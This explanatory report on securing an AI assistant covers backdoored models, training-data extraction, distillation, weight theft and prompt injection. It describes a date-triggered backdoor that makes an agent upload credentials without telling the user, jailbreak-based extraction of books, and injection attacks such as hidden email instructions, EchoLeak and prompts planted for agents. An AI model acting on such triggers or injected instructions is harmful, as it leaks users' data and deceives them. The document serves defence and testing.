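Suppose the software firm keeps case files on its own servers and replaces the hosted model with one downloaded from a public hosting site. It now depends on whoever uploaded the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two dangers. The files may contain malicious code that runs when someone loads the model, which ordinary malware scanners look for. Or somebody may have poisoned the weights, which leaves no malicious code for a scanner to find.

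In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built a model of the second kind to show what a dishonest publisher could do. They generated about 9,000 conversations in which an agent completes programming tasks, and made two copies of each. In one copy the system date was before 2026. In the other it was 2026, and the agent issued the correct command plus one that uploaded the user's credentials. The agent's reply to the user was the same in both copies.

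After fine-tuning on this mixture, the agents worked normally when the date was before 2026. When the date was in 2026, they sent the credentials in at least 99.6% of requests and, at normal settings, never mentioned it. They had not been trained to hide the upload, but they had never seen a reply that described it. The larger model scored about as well as the original model on 18 standard benchmarks, so a buyer who tested it in 2025 would have had good reason to accept it.

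In 161 further training runs, Pallakonda and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when they made up nearly half the data, while runs with about 1,000 or more commonly did. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent usually began to misbehave without the trigger, which makes the backdoor easier to detect.

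The firm could also poison its own model by accident. If it fine-tunes the model on the office's old correspondence, strangers will have written half the text. They could plant a trigger in their emails, but the model learns its behaviour from the replies, which caseworkers wrote. A contractor hired to write or tidy sample replies could poison the model more easily, because he controls both the email and the reply in each example.

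Add-ons for agents are an easier target, and there has been a real case. In September 2025 the security firm Koi Security reported on postmark-mcp, a free package on the public registry npm that let agents send email through the Postmark service. Its publisher had no connection with Postmark. The first fifteen versions worked as described, but the next, 1.0.16, added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address belonging to the publisher.

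That line would have bypassed one of the rules for the housing office. The wrapper allows a reply only to the address recorded in the open file, and it checks the address when the model submits a request to send. The request would have passed this check, and the tool would have added the extra recipient afterwards. The firm therefore has to apply the rule again at the mail server, after all third-party code has run.

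### What a buyer can check

Checking for tampering naturally starts with records of where the training text came from, which model a fine-tuned version started from and who changed it. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of risks, lists missing documentation between organisations as a source of risk in its own right. Good records show which models were trained on a source that turns out to be poisoned, though they cannot prove that every page was harmless.

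A digital signature lets a buyer check whether anyone has changed a model file since the publisher signed it. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the weights and signs it with a secret key, and the buyer computes the fingerprint again and checks that the two match. However, a dishonest publisher can sign a poisoned model. Many people also run compressed versions that third parties have repackaged, and the original signature does not cover those.

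Scanners search a model directly for backdoors. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner feeds the model the markers that normally open a conversation. This can make the model repeat fragments of its training text, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner then tests suspicious strings from these fragments. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually predictable. An approximate trigger often also activates the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't need to recover the exact string.

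According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no alarm on 13 clean ones. Those are good results from small samples. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. If the software firm thought that one in a hundred models like the one it downloaded had a backdoor, a clean scan would reduce its estimate to about one in 800.

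That calculation holds only for backdoors like those in the test, and Microsoft acknowledges that its method works best when the trigger produces a fixed output. Triggers based on meaning, such as "the year is 2028", are harder to find than fixed strings. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), only one of 512 text samples drawn from a model with such a trigger had anything to do with the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew the harmful behaviour, tried to work out such triggers from a model's internals. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Tests can also overstate how well a defence works. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly tested defences on models with little poison in their data, while a malicious model builder can use as much as they like.

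Other checks look for abnormalities in the model without searching for the trigger. Comparing weights requires a clean model trained in the same way, and a publisher could lie about how they trained theirs. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a comparison that flagged every backdoored model in its experiments but also two of six clean ones, which had been trained with smaller adjustments at each step. A correction removed the false alarms. Testers can also sample from the model with the randomness set very high, which sometimes reveals a hidden behaviour, or inspect each tool request before it runs. Pallakonda and colleagues tested several of these approaches on their own backdoor.

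| Check | What the buyer needs | Result in *SilentCall* | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety and factual benchmarks | Access to the model | No reliable difference between clean and poisoned models | Any backdoor whose trigger is missing from the test |
| Sampling with high randomness | The weights and a way to recognise the bad action | Bad action in 2–4% of samples from poisoned models, none from the clean one | Backdoors that stay hidden even then, actions nobody recognises |
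| Comparing weights | The original model and the training recipe | Poisoned models had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far from the original as clean ones | Models with a false or unknown recipe |
| Inspecting tool requests | Control of the wrapper | Every malicious request caught, 1.73% of harmless ones stopped | Harmful requests that look legitimate |

The perfect score in the last row comes from a single malicious command repeated in many conversations, so it is weak evidence about other commands. The false alarm rate is better evidence because the harmless commands were varied. If the same rate applied to the housing office, with 50,000 emails a year and two tool requests for each, the monitor would stop about 1,730 harmless requests a year, or 33 a week, which twelve caseworkers could tolerate.

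For a small firm, controlling what the model can do is the best use of limited time. Hu and colleagues also recommend checking actions before they run, since nobody can guarantee clean training data. The rules that limit which file the assistant opens and where it sends replies work whether or not the model has a backdoor. They do not stop a poisoned model from giving the right person false information, so it could still tell Ms Okafor that she has missed a deadline when she has not.

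### Who answers for a tampered model

The software firm is still the provider of the finished system under the AI Act even if the downloaded model had a backdoor before the firm fine-tuned it. If that system is high-risk, the firm cannot pass its Article 15 duty back to whoever planted the backdoor.

Whether the firm also becomes the model's provider depends on how much training it did. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models set an indicative threshold of one third of the computation used to train the original. Computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so a firm that retrained all the weights of a 13-billion-weight model from the 2025 study would need about 87 billion tokens to reach the threshold, far more than a few thousand old letters contain.

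This threshold sensibly spares small firms from documenting a model they barely changed, but it doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous a change is. A thousand examples can install a backdoor, so someone who downloads a clean model, poisons it and uploads it again would normally stay far below the threshold. The Act would not treat that person as the provider of a new model. Criminal law might apply, but the person would have to be identified first.

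An injured person can claim more easily under the Product Liability Directive, which does not require her to prove that the maker of the finished product was careless. She can also claim against the maker of a defective component, and if both are liable, each owes her the full amount. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who gave a model away might therefore owe nothing, but a firm that built it into a product would still be liable.

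The firm might argue that nobody could have discovered the backdoor. The directive allows a defence where the state of scientific and technical knowledge made a defect impossible to discover, though member states may exclude it. The research on scanners would help the firm make this argument if the backdoor's trigger was based on meaning. But a claimant could reply that the product was defective because it let any model send any file to any address, which a tester could have discovered in an afternoon.

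The Act also specifies what some of the parties must tell each other. None of these duties expressly entitles a customer to a signed file or scan results, so the table also lists what the software firm and the office should ask for by contract.

| From | To | What the AI Act requires | What to add by contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Software firm | The model's abilities and limits, and the type and origin of its training data | Fingerprint of the exact file, scan results, notice before changes |
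| Supplier of a tool | Software firm | For high-risk systems, a written agreement on necessary information and technical access | List of the code inside the tool, signed updates |
| Software firm | Housing office | For high-risk systems, instructions for use, including known security risks | Name and version of the model, what the firm used to fine-tune it, list of add-ons |
| Housing office | Software firm | For high-risk systems, reports of risks and serious incidents | Samples of suspicious emails and replies, where data protection law allows |

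The first two rows have exceptions for free and open-source releases. Developers of open models without systemic risk don't have to give product builders the technical documentation, but they must still publish a summary of the training content. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt from the written agreement. A package like postmark-mcp could therefore be added to the assistant without any paperwork, and the firm would have to read the code itself or do without the tool.

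If the developer finds poisoned pages in its training data a year after the sale, the housing office may not hear of it unless contracts require the developer to tell the firm and the firm to tell the office.

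## Checking what a model gives away: training data, abilities and weights

A model that nobody has tampered with may still repeat passages of its training data, including private ones. A competitor can copy some of its abilities by training another model on its answers. A thief who copies the weights gets all the abilities and any training data the model has memorised. The software firm behind the housing office's assistant should check most carefully for leaks of training data, because its own fine-tuning could put applicants' letters into a model. Copied abilities and stolen weights mainly threaten the developer, but they also affect the firm's customers.

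### Measuring memorisation

Models learn mostly general patterns from their training text, but they store some passages closely enough to reproduce them. *The Files are in the Computer* (Grimmelmann, 2024) calls a piece of training data memorised if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model. Extraction means that a user deliberately gets the model to produce such a copy.

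A yes-or-no test suits this badly, since a chatbot may give a different reply each time. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore measure a probability. They take 100 tokens from a book, give the model the first 50 (the prefix) and calculate the chance that it continues with exactly the next 50 (the suffix):

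p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability of the first suffix token given the prefix, p₂ is the probability of the second token given the prefix and the first token, and so on. The calculation takes one pass through the model, but the tester must be able to see the token probabilities.

The product is normally tiny. Even a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would produce the whole suffix only about once in 200 tries. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1%, or one in 1,000 tries. To check that this threshold doesn't count lucky guesses as memorisation, they tested books published after the models' training data ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage had a probability above one in a quadrillion. The threshold probably misses some memorised passages, but it is very unlikely to include any that weren't memorised.

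The study moved this 100-token window through 200 books, ten characters at a time, and tested 14 models with published weights. The table gives the share of two books that lay inside a suffix with at least the stated probability. All three models in the table were trained on Books3, a pirated collection that contains both books.

| Model | Book | p at least 1% | p at least 10% | p at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
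| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Most of the models had memorised little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B, however, had memorised almost all of *1984*, even though it had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled from the whole collection. It could also generate nearly all of *Harry Potter* from the book's first few words. An author, or a person whose medical history was in the data, can therefore learn very little about their own text from a developer's average extraction rate.

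### Getting text out of commercial models

Companies that sell access to a model train it to refuse requests for long copyrighted passages and often filter its output too. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such products in August and September 2025. They gave each one the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more if it did. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words.

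Without a jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8%, but only after 258 random variations of the request, with altered spelling and word order. GPT-4.1 took 5,179 variations and stopped after the first chapter, at 4.0% of the book. These figures are from the best runs, and the settings differed for each model, so they can't be used to rank the products. Most other attempts recovered no more than a tenth of a book.

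Fine-tuning can also cause a model to reproduce memorised text. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row from any of the 81 test books. Afterwards, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, even when the training examples came only from Haruki Murakami's novels and the test books were by other authors.

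That headline figure needs careful interpretation because it combines 100 attempts at each excerpt and counts any match of five words or more. In the tests on other authors, about three quarters of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Some books were reproduced much more extensively, though. Runs of at least 50 words from GPT-4o covered 68.9% of *Coraline*.

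The comparisons are stronger evidence than the headline result. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels recovered about as much text as training on Murakami's, while training on machine-written stories recovered very little, so the fine-tuning seems to have brought back text the models had stored earlier. Liu and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 405B before and after the training that makes it a chat assistant. The earlier version readily reproduced stored text and the later one hardly did, but fine-tuning the later version restored most of what the earlier one had produced. A test through a chat window therefore mainly measures how well the safeguards work.

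Exact matching misses copies with a few changed words. Testers can estimate how likely a model is to produce such copies by sampling many answers, but this takes a lot of compute. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a method that needs less compute. It searches the model's most probable continuations and gives a lower bound on the true risk.

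### When a model counts as anonymous

European data protection law covers personal data but not anonymous information. If a model's weights are anonymous, a firm can copy and sell the model without owing duties to the people in its training data. The European Data Protection Board, made up of the EU's privacy authorities, considers a model anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood of extracting personal data about those people directly from the model, and an insignificant likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not (EDPB, 2024, Opinion 28/2024). The authorities judge each model separately and consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used".

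IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* explains that the controller, the organisation responsible for the data, has to supply evidence. The Board gives no percentage for "insignificant", and a probability per query would not be enough to decide whether a model passes. If a prompt reveals a person's diagnosis once in 1,000 tries, one curious user will probably never see it, but a script that sends the prompt 3,000 times has a 95% chance of getting it at least once, for a few dollars. The lawyer therefore has to say how many attempts are reasonably likely before the tester can say whether the model passes.

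He also has to say which kinds of access count. If any customer can fine-tune a model, Liu and colleagues' results are a good reason to include fine-tuning in the test. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* adds that the assessment should take into account unintended reuse or disclosure of the model. So a model would be hard to treat as anonymous if only its filters keep personal data from coming out, because a thief who copied the weights could run it without the filters.

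The Board's case-by-case test fits the extraction results better than the position Hamburg's data protection authority had taken in July 2024, that language models store no personal data because they hold only relationships between fragments of words. Figures for famous books don't carry over directly to private letters, because websites repeat passages of *Harry Potter* many times and repetition makes memorisation more likely. But a single copy can be enough for a model to memorise a text. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) recovered names, telephone numbers and addresses from GPT-2, some of which appeared in only one training document.

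### Munich and London

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled within a week of each other on whether a model can itself be a copy of the works it was trained on, and reached opposite conclusions.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the Munich Regional Court found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and held that this was a reproduction under copyright law. The court also ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes a passage that describes the probabilities of the memorised tokens as "often close to 100%". Cooper and colleagues multiply token probabilities like these together.

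OpenAI relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, reports that the court accepted the exception for assembling training data but not for training the model itself.

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK and dropped its claims about training and outputs. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that this left the narrower copyright question of whether Stability AI had imported or dealt in an "infringing copy", namely the model. The High Court ruled that it had not, because the model did not store or reproduce Getty's works.

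The two cases raised different legal questions and relied on different evidence, so the judgments don't show that text models contain copies and image models do not. GEMA could show that the product output lyrics. Getty argued that a model could be an infringing copy even if nobody had made an actual copy inside it, so its case did not depend on extracting pictures. Some image models do memorise individual pictures, and a claimant who measured this might bring a different case to a London court.

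Both cases are under appeal, OpenAI's at the Higher Regional Court in Munich and Getty's at the Court of Appeal in the UK. Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025 because, in a judge's words quoted by Tobitt (2025), the point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the November 2026 hearing. The Munich chamber has also applied its reasoning to music. Conventus Law reports that the chamber prohibited Suno, a US song-generation company, from reproducing six compositions through memorisation in its model.

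Scholars disagree about whether a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it. Grimmelmann argues that it is, no matter how its owner limits the output. In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik objects that the Munich court stretched "reproduction" to cover an accidental side effect of training and undermined the exception for data mining. His concern about the exception is serious, since a developer can't know in advance which works a model will memorise. But whether the memorisation was accidental doesn't affect whether the model contains the text.

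In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect American courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only where extracting the work is straightforward. The courts have not yet decided the question. By this test, Llama 3.1 70B would probably contain a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*. Cases between these are harder to decide. For example, a court could consider text hard to extract from Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it took a jailbreak, or easy because a short program found a jailbreak in 258 tries. Lemley discloses that he used to represent defendants in some of the AI cases the paper discusses.

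The EU's Court of Justice has not ruled on whether a trained model is a copy, and the Munich chamber saw no need to refer the question to it, as Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* (2025) notes. The Court of Justice's first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*, may not settle the question. Like Company, a Hungarian press publisher, complains about answers from Google's Gemini chatbot. Advocate General Szpunar, whose role is to advise the court without binding it, gave his opinion on 3 November. He found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He therefore considers the questions about training hypothetical and answers them partly provisionally, including with the view that training involves reproduction.

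The part of the case he considers relevant concerns text that the chatbot looks up. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* shows why it matters whether a chatbot looked text up or learned it in training. The article at issue appeared in July 2023, within the period of the alleged infringement, so the model had very probably not trained on it. The chatbot almost certainly fetched the publisher's web page and summarised it. Google may still have breached copyright, according to the opinion reported in Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026), but an extraction test on the model would have found nothing.

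### What the housing office's model knows about Ms Okafor

The invented housing office's assistant also works mainly with text it looks up, such as Ms Okafor's file in the case system. The model's weights contain nothing from that file unless the developer trains on its customers' data. Even a perfect result in an extraction test would therefore not show whether the assistant sends her file to a stranger, for instance because of a hidden instruction in an email.

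If the firm fine-tunes a model on the office's old correspondence, the weights may store parts of the letters. The rules on files and recipients would then no longer protect that text, because the model can produce it without opening a file.

| Where her data are | How they could reach a stranger | What to check | How to remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case system | The assistant opens her file and sends it | Tool permissions and recipient rules | Delete the record |
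| Input of an earlier run | The next email joins the old input | Whether the wrapper clears it | Clear it after each run |
| Developer's logs | A break-in, a court order or later training | Contract terms and account settings | Agree a date for deletion |
| Weights after fine-tuning | A prompt resembles her letter | Extraction tests | Retrain without her letters |

The last row is the most expensive to fix. If Ms Okafor has a right to have her data erased, the office can quickly delete a file, but nobody can find and delete her letter among billions of weights. The firm might have to discard the fine-tuned model and start again from the original.

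A firm that trains a model on applicants' letters can measure the danger of it revealing their illnesses before selling it. The usual 50-token test is poorly suited to this, because a leak could be just two words naming an illness. The firm also needs a control, because a model may guess a common illness without having memorised anything. It could write 200 letters from invented applicants, each with an illness, put a random half of them into the training data, and later prompt the model with the opening of each letter. If the model names the right illness for 31 of the 100 letters it trained on and 4 of the 100 it never saw, about 27 of the correct answers probably come from memorisation.

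With a result like that, the firm should not release the model. It could remove names and medical details before training, delete repeated letters, or drop the fine-tuning and let the assistant look up standard replies instead. Dropping the fine-tuning is the safest choice for a small firm, because a caseworker can correct a standard reply without retraining the model.

The Board also expects organisations that deploy other people's models to make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer processed personal data unlawfully. A firm that uses a hosted model can't inspect the training data, but it can ask for the developer's extraction tests, including how many attempts the developer made and whether the tests covered fine-tuning.

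### Training a rival on a model's answers

In distillation, the model that learns is the student and the model it imitates is the teacher. In the classic form, the student sees the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives "approved" 70%, "granted" 25% and everything else 5%, the student learns that two words fit, whereas ordinary text would show only the word that happened to appear. Training adjusts the student to reduce

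−Σ p(teacher) × log p(student),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. The result is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

Hosted models rarely reveal all these probabilities, so a competitor collects prompts and answers and uses them as fine-tuning examples. Answers that include worked reasoning are especially valuable. The Chinese developer DeepSeek demonstrated this on its own models in January 2025 by fine-tuning a model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its much larger R1 model. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition. A model of the same size that learned by trial and error, instead of from R1's examples, solved 47.0%.

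A developer can run the same experiment on its own product to measure how much it gives away. It trains a weaker model, the student, on a set number of the product's answers and measures how much of the gap between their scores the student closes. For example, if the product scores 80 points and the student improves from 40 to 64 after training on 100,000 answers, the student has closed 24 of the 40 points, or 60%. Any good examples would produce some of that gain, so the developer should train a second student on the same number of answers written by people for comparison. Repeating the test with fewer answers shows how early the developer's monitoring has to raise an alarm.

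Several developers reported large-scale collection of their models' outputs in early 2026. Anthropic said in February that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A busy legitimate customer could reach the average of roughly 670 exchanges per account, so a limit on each account would not have stopped them. A developer has to recognise that thousands of accounts belong together, for example from shared payment details or similar prompts. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its reasoning. OpenAI complained about DeepSeek to a committee of the US Congress.

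In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

The Chinese reply describes the technique correctly. Developers everywhere distil their large models into smaller, cheaper ones, as DeepSeek did in its own experiment. But the reply doesn't address the complaint about fraudulent accounts, which concerns how a company got the answers and whether it had permission. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much they contributed to the Chinese models. Reuters cites a US official who called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, and two people familiar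 with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several.

### The law on distillation

No law discussed here prohibits distillation as such, though contract law comes closest. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of answers to build competing models, and a customer who breaks them can lose the account and face a claim for damages. But a contract binds only the parties to it. A company that buys a collection of answers from a reseller may never have accepted the terms, and a judgment against a company abroad can be hard to enforce.

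Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A developer sends its model's answers to anyone who pays, so a single answer is hardly secret. US law also permits reverse engineering, which is working out how a product functions by studying it. A developer has a better case against someone who used deception to take reasoning that it hides from customers, or who collected answers on a huge scale. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a US federal appeals court held that a competitor could misappropriate a trade secret by using a bot to scrape a large part of an insurance-quote database, even though anyone could look up single quotes. EU law also allows people to study and test a product they have lawfully obtained, unless a valid duty, such as one in a contract, restricts them.

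Liability under computer-misuse law depends on how the company gained access. After *Van Buren*, a customer with a valid account probably does not exceed its authorised access by using the model's answers for a forbidden purpose. Using stolen passwords is different, and opening new accounts after the developer has banned the company may be too, because the Ninth Circuit held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) that a firm acted without authorisation when it kept accessing Facebook after being told to stop.

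A developer therefore needs logs that connect accounts to each other and record what the developer told the account owners and when. These logs also contain customers' prompts, which for the housing office could include applicants' letters. The office's contract should therefore say how long the developer keeps the logs and who may read them.

### Stolen weights

Distillation gives a competitor an imitation of the model, usually a weaker one, whereas a thief who copies the weights has the model itself. The developer can then change its passwords and fix the vulnerability, but the stolen copy will still work. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download, and Meta's takedown requests could not remove every copy. The weights leaked from people with permission to hold them, so controls on outsiders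 would not have prevented the leak.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, describes 38 ways to steal weights, from breaking into a server to bribing an employee. It defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources they might have |
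|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

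The levels are more useful than a company's statement that it takes "industry-leading" precautions, because each level specifies the attacker to be stopped. They are still expert judgements, since a full test of SL5 would require a thousand people working for several years, which is impractical, and a developer that has detected no theft may have missed one. Nevo and colleagues thought in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would take at least five years, with help from governments.

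Developers have claimed to meet more modest standards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a standard meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most of its own staff, but not state attackers that target the company specifically or the most sophisticated insiders. That is roughly SL3 with some insiders left out. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended SL2 for models that could significantly help with cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that could automate AI research. These recommendations reflect the security the company thinks it will need, which may be more than it has. In both cases, an assessor should ask which attackers the current protections have been tested against, and by whom.

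Because model weights take up so much space, limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold them slows theft. At two bytes per weight, a model with 520 billion weights takes up about 1.04 terabytes. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours over an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the machines can send out only 10 gigabytes a day, the same copy takes 104 days, which gives the defenders time to notice. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut this to 26 days, with some loss of quality. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it limits outgoing traffic in this way. The limit has to leave room for the model's answers to customers, and it does not stop an insider from carrying the weights out on a disk.

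The law on stealing weights is much clearer than the law on distillation. Breaking into a server to copy weights is a crime under the computer-misuse laws of the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU's member states. Weights can also be trade secrets, but only if the developer has taken reasonable steps to protect them, so a developer with weak security can lose legal protection as well as the weights. In January 2026, a US jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for copying more than a thousand pages about the company's AI computing systems. A conviction can deter other insiders, but courts cannot retrieve weights from people who have downloaded them anonymously. Those people may not be liable under trade-secret law if they had no reason to know that the files were stolen.

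Stealing the developer's model would not expose the housing office's case files, because the weights don't contain them. But the thief could study the model indefinitely on private machines, with no account for anyone to suspend, and search for wording that makes it follow a stranger's instructions. The thief could then email that wording to the office. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to every customer. The software firm's contract should therefore require prompt notice of a theft, and the firm should repeat its own attack tests when it receives that notice.

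## Testing whether outsiders and users can steer the model against its rules

Anyone can email the housing office's assistant, so a stranger can try prompt injection, hiding instructions in a message, without stealing the model's weights. Caseworkers can also try to get around the assistant's limits with a jailbreak. The office should spend most of its testing time on prompt injection because strangers, unlike caseworkers, can't already open the files.

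### How an email becomes an instruction

Suppose the software firm has not yet added any of the rules from the STPA exercise. A stranger emails the office about a broken boiler. The email ends with an instruction, written in white on a white background, for the assistant to look up Ms Okafor's new address and include it in the reply.

1. The mail tool opens the message and returns all of its text. A caseworker looking at the same email would see only the part about the boiler.
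2. The wrapper adds the text to the model's input, after the system prompt.
3. The model predicts what comes next. This may be an answer about the boiler, or it may be a request for Ms Okafor's file.
4. If the model requests the file, the wrapper fetches it, because the case tool may open all 6,000 files.
5. The model writes a reply that contains the address, and the reply tool sends it to the stranger.

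The tools and the wrapper worked as the firm intended. David C gives a similar example in which a job candidate hides an instruction in her CV, telling the language model that scores it to approve her.

Parameterised queries protect databases from planted commands, and some ARM processors do something similar by tagging areas of memory with their purpose. Both separate instructions from data, which a language model doesn't do. David C therefore advises designers to assume that an attacker can use every tool the model can. An organisation that can't accept the remaining risk may have to do the job without a language model.

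A tester can send the boiler email to the copy of the case system that holds invented files. She should note how far each attempt gets, because if the model requests the wrong file and the wrapper refuses, the model has failed but the product has not. To decide whether an attack worked, she should search the outgoing mail for the invented address. Many researchers ask another language model to judge the results, but Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that hostile text can mislead the judge too.

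### Attacks on real products

In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's email and documents. The attacker sent an employee an email, which she did not have to open. When she later asked Copilot about a related subject, its search could bring the email into the model's input together with internal documents. The email contained instructions for the model to put sensitive details into the web address of an image. When her browser tried to load the image, it sent the details to the attacker's server. Aim's researchers got past both Microsoft's filter for injected instructions and a protection that removed outside links. Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers.

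The attack needed no tool for sending email, so a tester has to list every way text can leave a product, including links and pictures on a screen. The housing office's second rule limits where the reply tool can write but does not cover a picture in a draft that a caseworker opens. The software firm should also prevent drafts from loading anything from the internet.

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026, ranging from a hijacked browser assistant to poisoned memory. The browser assistant, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, requires a click to start any of nine built-in tasks, but Manifold Security found that it never checked whether a person had made the click. Any other browser extension could forge a click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar.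 Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, or critical for users who had turned on "Act without asking" mode.

The problem in this case was a missing check, which a programmer can add. Hidden text did not cause it, so a test of the model's resistance to injected instructions would never have found it. Poisoned memory is harder to deal with. An agent that saves notes for later can save a planted instruction among them, and that instruction may then affect tasks unrelated to the original message. The housing assistant keeps nothing between emails because of its third rule. If the firm adds a memory, it has to repeat the injection tests with several emails in a row.

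Legitimate companies also plant instructions for AI agents. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), a developer reported in December 2026 that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool had begun to answer ordinary requests with a long text addressed to AI agents. The text included a request for the computer's login name, the email address attached to the user's code changes, the public IP address, the agent's task and the instructions it was working under. The developer checked the connection's certificate, which pointed to Alibaba Cloud's own service rather than a tampered copy of the tool.

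Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the text and called it a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse. The company blamed a high rate of requests, but the developer also got the text after a single request. It promised to stop returning such countermeasures as prompts. There is no evidence that any agent sent the information back. The incident shows that a trusted supplier's response can contain instructions, so the housing assistant's tests should include text that arrives through the case tool as well as through the mailbox.

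### Whether planting instructions is unlawful

No court has settled whether a company may do what Alibaba Cloud did. It answered a request without entering anyone's computer, and the agent could have ignored the answer. A strict reading of *Van Buren* leaves injected emails outside the US hacking law, and on that reading the agent would only have opened information that its user let it open.

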